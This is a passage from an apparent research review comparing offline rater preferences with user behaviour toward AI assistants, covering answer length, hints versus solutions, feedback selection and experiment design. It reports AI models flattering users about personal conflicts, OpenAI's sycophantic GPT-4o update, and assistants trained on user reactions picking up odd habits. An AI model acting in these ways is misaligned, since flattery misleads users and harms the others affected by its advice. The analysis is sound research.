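Deployed assistants flatter people too. Cheng and colleagues asked AI models to judge 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had found the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of cases. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. These figures do not show which part of the models' training was responsible. In-use feedback can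 contribute, as it did in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. But if offline labels pushed these assistants towards should options, the push was too weak to stop them from flattering people about their personal conflicts.

The evidence on flattery makes the strong form of the aspirational claim hard to believe for personal advice, one of the areas where what people want conflicts most sharply with what they think they should want. The weak form is still possible. Raters and users may both like flattery on average, but raters may like it less than users do on certain prompts, perhaps those in which the user has plainly behaved badly. Researchers could test this by having strangers rate participants' conversations about their own conflicts and comparing those ratings with the participants' own.

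## Do offline judgments favour longer or more instructive answers than users do?

Offline raters tend to prefer longer answers, but so do people who ask their own questions, and the existing figures don't show which group likes length more. Research on instructive answers has mostly compared what people prefer with what helps them. The two often differ, but not consistently in the direction the aspirational claim predicts.

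### What AI models write when they aim to be popular

For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, where members vote on each other's answers. Because some questions attract far more readers than others, they ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question, then sorted the answers into four levels of engagement. For 900 of the questions, they asked AI models to write one answer aimed at each level.

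A language model then scored every answer on logic (claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning), emotion (feelings and appeals to values) and expression (readability, framing and memorable phrasing). The table shows how closely each score rose with the level of engagement, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the AI answers in the table.

| Quality | Real answers, subjective questions | Real answers, objective questions | AI answers, subjective questions | AI answers, objective questions |
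|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Emotion | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Expression | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

When the goal was more engagement, the model added much more explicit reasoning, but real answers with more explicit reasoning had slightly fewer votes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI models give too much weight to explicit logic and that real engagement is associated with emotion and expression.

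The table supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Real votes had almost no relation to emotion and only a weak one to expression. In answers meant to be more popular, the model also increased emotion and expression nearly as much as logic, so it seems to have increased every quality together.

The study compares AI models' versions of a popular answer with readers' votes on Quora, and finds that the models' versions are more effortful than the answers readers favour. This is only indirect evidence about offline labels and chat users. The models' writing may reflect the human labels they were trained on, but it may equally reflect their other training. Quora voters are often browsing rather than trying to solve a problem of their own, so they can vote for a witty answer that would be useless to the person who asked. Votes also depend on when an answer appeared and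 who wrote it.

The human evaluation in the same paper is closer to offline labelling. A hundred university students saw an unedited AI answer beside a real answer to the same question and said which they would rather like or endorse. In 60.4 percent of 134 pairs, most of them preferred the AI answer (95 percent confidence interval 52 to 68 percent), even though they thought the real answer looked more human in 93 percent of the pairs.

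Website voters slightly disfavoured explicit reasoning, while the students who rated answers side by side favoured AI answers that contained a lot of it. This difference may not reflect an aspirational tilt. Nobody posted the AI answers on the websites, where they might also have won votes, and the students may have liked them for some other reason, such as tidier writing.

A further test suggests that students did not prefer the AI answers for their explicit reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used a model to find over-explained passages in the AI answers and rewrite them more simply. With DeepSeek, this made the answers about 29 percent shorter. Students preferred the edited answers to real ones in 67.4 percent of 132 pairs, so the editing did not make the answers less popular and may have made them more popular, though the confidence intervals overlap and no student compared an edited answer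 directly with the unedited version.

### How much do people like long answers?

The preferred answers in preference datasets tend to be longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites 2024 work that identified this as the reason reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality. The size of the preference varies a lot. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a consistent but modest bias, with chosen answers only slightly longer than rejected ones. But in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, human annotators comparing Hindi answers for relevance preferred the longer one 85.6 percent of the time.

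AI judges usually favour longer answers more than human annotators do. In *PRIMEAPE*, the gap averaged 4.7 points, although two small models favoured longer answers slightly less than humans did. When human annotators called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges may therefore get labels that favour length more strongly.

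People who write their own prompts also prefer longer answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 paid participants asked their own questions and rated up to four answers to each on a scale from 1 to 100. Of the 12 features the researchers measured, length had the strongest link with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored about 5.6 points higher.

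In their written comments, at least 24 percent of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, compared with 7 percent who asked for shorter ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the automatic rules that counted these requests missed most of them. But the median answer in PRISM was only 57 words long, much shorter than today's assistants usually write, so many participants may have wanted only a second paragraph.

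In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chat assistant from the same starting model, and people then voted on the assistants' answers. The longer answer won 72 percent of the decisive votes. It won 57 percent when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81 percent when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

Part of that preference for longer answers was probably a preference for better models. The lowest-rated assistant had a median answer of 61 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and answers that short may have left out what people needed. After the researchers adjusted for formatting and for which model wrote each answer, the remaining effect of length was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, while lists and bold text had clearer effects. In a second round of voting on retrained assistants, length had a clear effect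 of its own.

Before that second round, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and could use them for further training. Five of the ten assistants then wrote longer answers. The lowest-rated one went from 61 to 508 tokens and gained the most in the ratings. However, the top-rated assistant from the first round, trained by GPT-6 Astra, cut its median answer from 519 to 305 tokens and stayed first. People may want answers that are long enough rather than as long as possible.

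Data from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, fit this interpretation. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from the site. One standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50 to about 59 percent among shorter answers, but only to between 51 and 52 percent among longer ones.

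They also separated votes cast after a single question from votes cast after a longer conversation. People who ask follow-up questions may be more likely to have a real purpose, though the researchers caution that users decide for themselves whether to continue. Bold text improved an answer's chances in an even contest by 3.7 percentage points after a single question, but by only 0.8 in longer conversations. The effect of length fell only from 2.6 points to 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of length should have fallen further if people with real purposes cared much less about it than casual visitors do.

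*Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 estimate that allows a rough comparison between arena users and paid participants. A model following a principle of preferring the longer answer reproduced 57.1 percent of the human labels from Chatbot Arena and 57.7 percent of those from PRISM's paid participants, where guessing would reproduce 50 percent. People in both datasets wrote their own prompts, so the preference for longer answers is not limited to raters who judge answers to someone else's question.

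Arena votes may still overstate how much ordinary users like length. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the visitor had enough time to read both answers. This removes careless votes, but it also removes votes from people who glanced at both answers and chose the one they could use immediately, as a busy user might. Some visitors also took their question from a prepared list, which puts them in much the same position as paid raters.

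Length is also hard to separate from quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated outputs at different levels of quality and asked people to compare them. Annotators picked the better output 66.9 percent of the time, but it was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the comparisons, so we can't tell whether they were responding to quality or length. The same doubt applies to most of the figures above. If the extra length adds something useful, raters and users can both prefer longer answers without any conflict between what people want and what they think they should want.

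### Do raters bear the cost of reading?

Having to read two long answers should make raters less keen on length, but only if they read them in full.

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how 300 paid annotators read the answers they were comparing. They blurred the text on the screen and had annotators reveal it by moving the mouse over it, because eye tracking would have required laboratory visits. Each annotator compared ten pairs of answers from the helpfulness data that Anthropic released in 2022, and three annotators judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

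Annotators often decided before they had finished reading. They rarely skipped words at the start of an answer, but skipped more towards the end. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. They reread part of the text in about half of the comparisons, most often in the answer they went on to choose.

Annotators don't always read the whole answer. A long answer can impress an annotator who hasn't finished it, which would favour effortful answers. But an annotator who stops early may also miss a useful warning or exercise in the last paragraph, which would hurt cautious and edifying answers. It is also unclear whether annotators reject an answer because they have read less of it, or stop reading because they have already rejected it.

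The experiment probably understates how much people skip long answers, since the researchers left out the longest tenth of the items and the answers averaged only about 136 words. But the blurring could have made people skip more, because some annotators in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down, and slower reading gives people more reason to skip.

Users also skim long answers. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 11 people tried AI assistants on health questions, and one assistant tended to write long answers. Participants often scanned these for relevant information, whereas people in an earlier study with shorter answers more often read them in full. Some of the 11 did not notice that the assistant had asked them a question mid-answer. Yet when the researchers asked about length, participants tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers.

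People approved of the thorough answer when asked about it but read it selectively when they had a use for it, which is close to what the aspirational claim predicts. But scanning doesn't prove that they would have chosen a shorter answer. They may like a long answer because they can pick out the part they need, as people do with a reference book. With 11 participants, the study can only suggest the possibility.

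Users also have to wait for an answer, and in *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured the effect of waiting separately from that of length. They could do this because heavy traffic on Compar:IA sometimes slowed a model down, so answers of the same length took different times to arrive. In 324,029 conversations, slower answers were not detectably more or less likely to win the vote. But doubling the wait made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23 percent. Nearly all of this drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. The researchers found an effect in the same direction in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies to people using the website WildChat.

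The study compared side-by-side votes with what the same kinds of visitors did next. It shows that such votes can miss a drawback both answers share. If both answers are slow, the delay cannot favour either of them, and the vote doesn't record that the visitor was tired of waiting. The same could happen with long answers. A rater who sees two answers of 600 words can say which is better, but her label doesn't record that she would rather have had 60. The study did not test this, because it held length fixed and measured only waiting. Leaving is also not always a bad sign, since some users leave because they have what they came for.

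A second result from Compar:IA suggests that how thorough an answer seems to raters depends partly on how it is displayed. To save money, the site sometimes showed visitors a stored answer, which appeared almost at once, instead of one that appeared gradually as the model wrote it. Chen and colleagues found 265 answers that had received decisive votes in both forms. The same text won 57 percent of these votes when it appeared gradually and 29 percent when it appeared at once. Voters were also less likely to call the instant version complete and more likely to call it superficial.

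The words were identical, so how complete the answers seemed depended partly on the display. Chat products usually show answers gradually, while a labelling tool may show both answers already finished. If raters and users differ in how often they call an answer thorough, the cause could be the display rather than the raters' detachment.

### Study aids and plans

With edifying answers, researchers can sometimes check directly whether the answer people prefer is also the one that helps them.

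Balepur and colleagues (2024), in *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"*, studied AI-written memory aids that link an unfamiliar word to a simpler one. They put the aids into a flashcard app and gathered 2,684 preferences from 45 students, some from the students' ratings of the aids and others from how well the students learned the words. The aids that students thought helpful were not always the ones that helped them learn.

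These students needed the aids they were rating, so the gap is between what users liked and what helped them learn, not between offline raters and users. The disagreement also doesn't show that students favoured either easy, amusing aids or demanding ones. They may have made honest mistakes, since people are often poor judges of what will help them remember.

Balepur and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *A Good Plan Is Hard to Find*. They gave 126 people 300 multi-step questions, along with step-by-step plans written by AI models. The participants made 5,584 comparisons between plans and 4,388 attempts to answer questions with them. Their preferences did not accurately predict which plans helped, and they were about as successful with plans they had preferred as with plans they had not.

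Reward models did no better at picking the helpful plans. Brevity was one of the features most strongly linked to preference, although it did not predict success. This differs from the usual preference for longer answers. Someone about to follow a plan may see extra length as more work, while someone reading an explanation may see it as more information.

This study compares judgments of how plans look with the results of using them. Raters tended to prefer shorter plans, the opposite of what we would expect if they favoured effortful plans because they did not have to follow them. But the raters were the same kind of people as those who used the plans, and they knew what the task involved. A rater who never had to follow a plan might not mind a long one. To test for an aspirational tilt, the experiment would need a third group who only judged the plans.

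### Hints and finished solutions

The clearest evidence that users can want finished solutions when they should get hints comes from a school experiment. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) split nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey into three groups for mathematics practice. One group had an ordinary chat assistant built on GPT-4, another had a version instructed to give hints and not the full answer, and the third had only their books and notes.

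Students who used the ordinary assistant scored 48 percent higher in practice than the group without AI, but 17 percent lower on a later exam that they took without help. Students who used the hint-giving version scored 127 percent higher in practice and about the same as the group without AI on the exam. Hints therefore led to better exam results than finished solutions did.

The researchers also gave the hint-giving assistant the correct solutions and information about common mistakes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of hints. The ordinary assistant often got the mathematics wrong, which probably explains why students with hints did better even during practice, when a finished solution should have helped more.

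The students did not choose between the two assistants, so their results don't show which they would have picked. But those with the ordinary assistant did not think they had learned less. If students can't tell that finished solutions are harming them, they may choose those solutions even without present bias. A rater with teaching experience might then prefer the hint because she knows more about learning, rather than because she is detached from the homework.

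Anthropic's 2025 education report provides some evidence of what students ask for when they can choose. Anthropic analysed more than half a million conversations between Claude and people with university email addresses. In about 47 percent of them, the student sought an answer or finished work with little back-and-forth. In the rest, the student worked through the problem or text with Claude.

This suggests that students want both kinds of help, but it doesn't clearly show that they prefer either one. A student who asks for a direct answer may be checking work she has already done, and one who has a long conversation may be trying to get a finished essay piece by piece. Anthropic did not ask raters which kind of reply they would have preferred in the same conversations. Without those ratings, we can't compare the figure with offline judgments, and the late-night homework example remains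 a plausible but undocumented case of the tilt.

### What programmers accept

Records of use are better in programming, because a code editor can log whether a person accepts a suggestion and whether the finished program works. The aspirational answer might be a fix with tests and an explanation, while the one the user wants in the moment might be a quick patch that makes the error message go away.

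In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar et al., 2024), an early study of this kind, more than 200 programmers worked on coding tasks with help from AI models of different strengths, through either suggestions in the editor or a chat window. Models with higher scores on standard coding tests made programmers more productive, though the gains were not proportional to the difference in scores. But the programmers' preferences, including how often they accepted suggestions, did not correlate with their performance.

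In this setting, test scores, which involve no users, were a better guide to what helped than people's choices during use. This supports the point that choices during use can be poor measures of benefit. It does not show that offline human raters would have chosen differently, because the standard tests only check whether code runs correctly.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi et al., 2025) came closer to comparing preferences in two settings. Its add-on for a popular code editor offered programmers two suggestions from different models while they worked on their own projects. Programmers chose between the suggestions more than 11,000 times, and the resulting ranking of ten models differed from the rankings in existing evaluations.

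The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the work itself, since real projects involve longer files, unfinished code and a wider mix of tasks than the usual tests. This difference in prompts would arise even if raters and users had identical tastes. A ranking of models also can't show which kind of answer people favoured, because a model can rise by producing code that is more accurate, shorter or better explained. To test whether offline raters favour more aspirational answers, researchers could select pairs of suggestions from programmers' own projects in which one is a quick patch and the other a more careful fix, then ask programmers outside the project which they prefer.

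## What can comparing offline labels with deployment behaviour establish?

Comparing offline labels with records of how people use an assistant can show that raters and users favour different answers, but it can rarely show that the raters' detachment is the reason. The two groups usually also differ in who they are, which questions and answers they see, how the answers appear on screen, what instructions they follow and how researchers measure their preferences. Any of these differences can make an aspirational tilt appear where there is none or hide a real one.

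### What changes along with detachment

Former teachers hired as raters may prefer hints more than students do because of their training alone. Raters who are unusually fond of finished solutions could instead cancel out a real tilt toward hints.

A difference in the mix of prompts can make raters and users appear to disagree even when their preferences are the same. Suppose 70 percent of both groups prefer a hint for homework, and 20 percent of both prefer one for office work. If homework makes up 80 percent of the prompts that raters see but only 20 percent of those that users send, raters will prefer hints 60 percent of the time and users 30 percent, a gap due entirely to the mix of prompts.

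If raters and users have different mixes of tasks, overall preference rates can hide a skew in the raters' labels. Suppose raters prefer hints 10 percentage points more often than users do, both on homework and on other tasks. If homework makes up 40 percent of the raters' prompts and 60 percent of the users', hints can still win half the time in both groups.

Collections of real prompts differ in ways that can change a study's conclusions. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared conversations from LMSYS, where people mostly tested models, with conversations from WildChat, where they mostly did everyday tasks. The prompts that led to praise were of higher quality than average in WildChat but of the lowest quality in LMSYS, partly because LMSYS users praised models for going along with attempts to get around safety training. A researcher who counted praise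 as approval would draw different conclusions about caution from the two collections.

Raters also often judge answers from a model still in training, while users see only the released version. If the company has already removed most needless refusals, users have few chances to show how much they dislike them, and a comparison could miss a real tilt towards caution in the labels.

This sort of mismatch arises easily. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya et al., 2025), crowd workers chatted with an AI model and rated the conversations, and outsiders then rated some of the same conversations as if they had been the user. For conversations about factual topics, users gave an average of 3.96 out of 5 and outsiders gave 3.56. The lower average may not mean that outsiders were harder to please, because it covers only 46 of the 157 conversations in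 the users' average. The researchers picked conversations for outsiders to rate from every level of the users' ratings of how well the model matched their style. Users who gave low style ratings also tended to dislike the conversation, so the outsiders probably rated a larger share of conversations that users disliked.

How answers are displayed also affects their ratings. On Compar:IA, Chen and colleagues found that when both answers appeared gradually, visitors gave each a thumbs up 5.6 percent of the time. The rate for an answer that appeared all at once was 3.0 points lower beside a gradual answer but only 1.4 points lower beside another instant one, so the contrast roughly doubled the drop. A blunt answer might similarly make a cautious one stand out, and raters who see both could reward or punish the caution more than a user who sees one answer would.

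People also read differently when they see two answers instead of one. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to track workers' eyes as they read answers from AI models. Workers shown one answer finished it early and reread parts of it, while those shown two read the left one faster than the right. A warning in the last paragraph might therefore influence a user who rereads the answer but go unnoticed by a rater who is moving on to the next one.

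Raters' guidelines can also create a tilt, for example by rewarding humility, or hide one by favouring the shorter of two equal answers.

Raters also know less about what the user is after, and no instruction can fully make up for that. Liu and colleagues took conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. They had a stronger model write one new answer that took the complaint into account and another that ignored it. Given only the original request, a reward model scored the answer based on the complaint higher 19 percent of the time. Given the complaint as well, it did so 48 percent of the time. People have a similar problem when they judge someone else's emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), third-party labels for the emotions in a post agreed poorly with the writer's own.

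A rater who doesn't know what the user needs may choose the fuller or safer answer because it covers more possibilities. That choice would look the same as a preference for later benefits.

### How selective feedback can reverse a ranking

Most users never rate an answer, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose a company gives each of two types of answer to 10,000 people:

| | Type A | Type B |
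|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Share of satisfied users who click thumbs up | 1% | 2% |
| Thumbs up | 80 | 140 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of dissatisfied users who click thumbs down | 3% | 3% |
| Thumbs down | 60 | 90 |
| Positive share of all clicks | 57% | 61% |

Type A satisfies more people, but type B gets the better ratings because its satisfied users click twice as often.

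Suppose students are more satisfied with hints than with finished solutions, but those who get a solution click thumbs up in relief, while those who get a hint go back to their equations without rating it. If raters also prefer hints, the company will wrongly conclude that raters and users disagree. The opposite error is possible if students copy the solution and close the window without clicking. The ratings would then make hints look more popular than they are, which could hide a real skew toward hints in the raters' labels.

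Collecting more clicks would not solve the problem. For type A, the company sees only that 0.8 percent of users clicked thumbs up and 0.6 percent clicked thumbs down. It would see the same figures if only half the users were satisfied, 1.6 percent of that half clicked thumbs up, and 1.2 percent of the dissatisfied half clicked thumbs down.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated selective feedback on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The raw share of positive feedback was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when the researchers supplied rough information about response rates. Without it, their corrections were still wrong by 22 to 33 points. They suggest that companies can get this information from their feedback counts, but companies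 can't distinguish dissatisfied users from satisfied ones who rarely click using the counts alone. Surveying a random sample of users would be safer if most of them replied.

Feedback rates vary widely between products. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of users give feedback such as a thumbs up. On Compar:IA, which exists to collect opinions, visitors cast a final vote in 36 percent of conversations and reacted to an individual message in 13 percent. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users at Meta gave a Love reaction (a heart) to about 0.1 percent of the assistant's messages.

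Those hearts were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, such as companionship and personal writing, and people often gave them when signing off. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. A heart may therefore reflect how far along the conversation is as much as the quality of the answer. The high share of thumbs up that Sharma and colleagues found for potentially disempowering conversations could also partly reflect which users choose to give ratings.

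Some users give feedback in their next message instead. Liu and colleagues found that such feedback was common and mostly critical, with little praise. It is also hard to collect automatically. In fully annotated conversations, an AI model found only 36 percent of the messages that human readers had marked as feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

This kind of feedback can give a misleading picture of how users feel about refusals, because it omits complaints from people who leave after a refusal without writing another message. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3 percent of answers and were about as common among criticised answers as among praised ones. Given the missing complaints, this is weak evidence that users don't mind refusals, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the Arena votes. Meta's hearts can mislead in the other direction.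 Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, and it sometimes gave low scores even to appropriate refusals, because users seldom give refusals a heart. A researcher could therefore find that users are indifferent to caution or hostile to it, depending on which kind of feedback she counted.

### What copying, staying and returning mean

Companies can avoid relying on ratings by recording what people do, but the same action can have several meanings.

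Copying text looks like approval, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that not copying doesn't show disapproval. Users often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy from a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. The researchers' method estimates how likely each answer is to prompt copying and adjusts for that.

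However, their method treats every copy as a sign that the user liked the answer. A student may copy a solution because she trusts it, or because her deadline is close. A programmer may copy code to test it. The researchers tested their method on simulated copying, so the results can't show how often this assumption fails with real users.

Treating copying as a sign of preference also favours want options over should options. A student can paste a finished solution into her homework but has no reason to paste a hint. Users would therefore seem to prefer solutions even if they valued hints more, and raters who preferred hints would seem to have an aspirational tilt.

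A long conversation may mean that the user is interested or that the assistant keeps failing. In 34 WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues annotated in full, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onward contained feedback, and little of it was praise. This is ambiguous evidence of failure, because their definition of negative feedback includes asking for information missing from the last answer. Both frustrated users and curious users learning from a series of hints do this.

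Whether a user comes back later is equally ambiguous. Han and colleagues found that users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. But friendly people may be more likely both to give hearts and to return. A user may also stay away because the assistant solved her problem, or return because its advice did not work.

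A perfect record of what people choose would not establish what they want. If present bias affects users, their choices at midnight will differ from those they would make for themselves on a calmer day, and both sets of choices are their own. Usage data can therefore show what raters fail to predict about users, but it can't be the standard for judging whether the raters are correct.

### An experiment that would settle the question

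To isolate the effect of detachment, researchers would have to keep the people, prompts and answers the same and change only the circumstances of the choice. A university course would be a convenient place to start, because many students need help with the same problems by the same deadline.

For each problem, the researchers would prepare a hint and a finished solution, both correct. They would randomise whether a student chooses between them two days before she starts the problem or when she gets stuck, and whether she sees both options or only one. She would then receive the answer she chose and use it for her homework, because if the choice had no consequences, even students who needed help would be in much the same position as raters.

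The students should see short previews rather than full answers, because someone who has read the solution no longer needs the hint. No student should judge the same pair twice, since she might repeat her earlier choice. Each student would see every condition, each on a different problem, and across students every problem would appear in every condition.

Choosing in advance for oneself is still not quite the same as rating answers for a stranger. So the students should also judge some answers to problems from a course that they are not taking, which students on that course would judge as well. Four comparisons would then separate the possible causes:

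| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Choosing two days ahead or when stuck, with both options on screen | The effect of timing |
| Seeing both options or only one, when stuck | The effect of the display |
| Choosing ahead for oneself or judging for another course | The effect of not needing the answer |
| Choosing when stuck or looking back a week later | Whether students stand by their choices |

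The follow-up a week later should include a short test as well as a question about regret. If students who chose solutions did badly on the test and wished they had taken the hint, present bias would be a plausible explanation. If they did well and had no regrets, the hint was probably not the "should" option for them. To measure how each answer affects learning, the researchers could also pick the answer themselves in a small random share of cases, whatever the student chose.

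Researchers should also ask students which option offers more now and which offers more later, rather than assume it. Automatic measures of the text would be a poor substitute for the students' judgments. When Chen and colleagues analysed the PRISM ratings, people who said they valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, but not to answers that scored well on automatic measures of it.

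The number of choices needed depends on how small a tilt the researchers want to detect. For shares near 50 percent, the usual formula is:

choices per arm = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (difference)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80 percent. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes about 390 independent choices in each arm, or condition, of the experiment. Detecting 5 points takes about 1,570, and 2 points about 9,800. The raw gap in reversals at Quickflix was roughly 2 points, while the invented homework example produced a tilt of 23 points with a beta of 0.75. A few hundred choices could therefore reveal a large tilt, but finding none would not rule out a small one.

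Showing students one option at a time requires more data. A student who sees only the hint can't choose between it and the solution, so the researchers would have to compare how often some students accept the hint with how often others accept the solution. To detect a 2-percentage-point change in the difference between those rates when students choose while stuck instead of ahead of time, they would need about 19,600 students' decisions in each of four groups.

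People's inconsistency further increases the number of choices needed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared the same two answers in two sessions and preferred the same one both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Even when they had first called one answer much better, they preferred it again only 74 percent of the time. If each choice had a 20 percent chance of going against the person's real preference, two choices would agree 68 percent of the time, which matches the overall figure. At that error rate, a 10-point shift in real preferences would appear as only a 6-point shift in choices, and detecting it would take about 1,090 choices per arm instead of 390.

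These figures are also based on treating every choice as independent, but choices by the same student are not. If each arm has different students, each student makes 20 choices, and any two choices by the same student have a correlation of 0.05, the researchers would need almost twice as many choices. Putting every student in every arm avoids most of this increase, because a student's general liking for hints then affects all the arms equally.

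Treating prompts from the same user as independent can make results look more certain than they are. When Han and colleagues tested versions of Meta's assistant on live users, they treated a million prompts per version as independent, although one person could have sent many of them. On that assumption, a rise in hearts from 0.1 to about 0.11 percent was only just statistically significant, so allowing for repeat users might have made it inconclusive.

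A clear result from one course would support only the weak form of the aspirational claim, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with other requests, such as health plans and legal questions.

### How close existing studies come

As of December 2026, no published study appears to combine these elements, although several contain one or two of them.

Chang and colleagues let workers pick their own topics and used both single and side-by-side displays. But workers who saw one answer at a time compared it with the assistant's previous answer, so the two displays involved different pairs of answers. Numaya and colleagues had users and outsiders rate the same conversations, but the two groups were different people, and the outsiders agreed little even with one another.

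In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 people chose between replies in their own conversations with AI models. The researchers assigned the topics at random, and participants chose after the conversation had ended, when they no longer needed a reply. They had also just written their own ideal reply, which may have changed what they looked for.

Following up with users later has been the hardest part to do well. In *RLHS* (2025), participants rated an assistant in a marketplace scenario, then rated it again after learning the outcomes. An assistant trained on immediate feedback scored slightly higher than one trained on simulated hindsight in the first rating, but clearly lower in the second. However, participants only read about the outcomes and did not experience them.

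In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight participants install a browser extension that asked them to rate their real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The extension asked again when a seemingly related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Of the 71 conversations with both ratings, trust changed in 40 and fell in 32 of those. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it had been repealed.

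That participant had discovered a mistake, which is different from regretting an indulgence. The study also gave participants no alternative answer to choose, so it can't show whether their first ratings favoured want options. The fall in trust was only just statistically significant, and the researchers found no significant change in the four other qualities they tested.

Chat companies could run much of the missing experiment themselves. OpenAI could randomly assign ChatGPT users to see one reply or two, then send the same pairs to paid raters. Compar:IA similarly chose at random when to show a stored answer. Chen and colleagues could detect the effect of the display with about 1,000 decisive votes because the effect was as large as 26 points.

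## Would training on in-the-moment choices serve users better?

Training on the choices users make in the moment could correct an aspirational tilt, but it is risky. When OpenAI and Meta trained assistants partly on quick user reactions, OpenAI's became flattering and Meta's began saying goodbye for no reason. Asking people what they would ideally want, or asking them again once they know how things turned out, has worked better in a few short experiments. Whether such a tilt needs correcting depends on who should decide what counts as a good answer.

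### Is the tilt a fault?

Suppose a student asks for a finished solution at midnight and gets a hint because raters who compared such answers preferred hints. She knows when the homework is due, how tired she is and whether the exam matters to her. The raters knew none of this, and their choice had no consequences for them. She also never agreed to let other people's views of what is good for her shape the reply, and she may not realise that they did. On this view, the skew toward aspirational responses is a fault even if hints help most students, because it overrides the choices of those they don't help.

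Training on in-the-moment choices can also go against what a user wants. If the student would have chosen on Sunday to get a hint on Monday night, an assistant that gives her the solution overrides that preference. Anderson and colleagues point out that people trust mentors and therapists partly because they will say unwelcome things. They add that a user's satisfaction leaves out everyone else. A man may enjoy hearing that he was right about a quarrel, but the advice affects other people too.

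This second case depends on raters' preferences matching what users would choose on reflection, and they may not. Kivetz and Simonson found with luxury rewards that some people choose, on reflection, to indulge themselves more. Raters who favour restraint for everyone would misjudge both what those people want in the moment and what they would plan for themselves.

As a compromise, Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that developers would train for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. The assistant would briefly justify any pushback, and users could overrule it. Consent removes much of the objection to paternalism. But overruling the assistant is also an in-the-moment choice, so the mode would help least when temptation is strongest, unless users could also make it harder to switch off.

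### What are raters supposed to do?

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have, and a tilt means something different in each:

- **Extension:** raters apply the designers' judgment, and the designers can overrule them.
- **Evidence:** raters' answers help designers find out a fact, which may be a fact about what some community prefers.
- **Authority:** raters represent the public, so designers have a reason to follow their decision even when they disagree with it.

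Coyne classes OpenAI's InstructGPT work as extension because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. They also chose contractors partly for agreeing with them. If raters have this role, a tilt toward hints is a mistake only if the company didn't want hints. If users dislike the result, their complaint is with the company's policy. Coyne sees an advantage in keeping responsibility with the developer, but also a risk of elitism and paternalism.

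Anthropic's 2022 project is closer to evidence, since its researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Any tilt toward aspirational responses is a measurement error if the labels are meant to predict what users would pick. But if they are meant to identify what helps students learn, the raters could be right and the students wrong, and exam results could show which.

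Authority is a poor fit for the homework case, because it is hard to see why even a perfectly representative panel of raters should decide how one adult does her homework. Coyne argues that raters could have authority only as a random or representative group whose decisions the company has agreed to respect, and recommends that role for questions such as whether an assistant should take sides in a political controversy.

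Coyne mainly recommends collecting labels separately for each quality and giving raters a role that suits it. A general question such as "which answer is better?" leaves raters to guess whether they should speak for the company, report what they know or state their own taste. If a company then removes raters who disagree with its staff and presents the labels as the public's preferences, it is wrongly claiming to be neutral.

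### How engagement can rise while welfare falls

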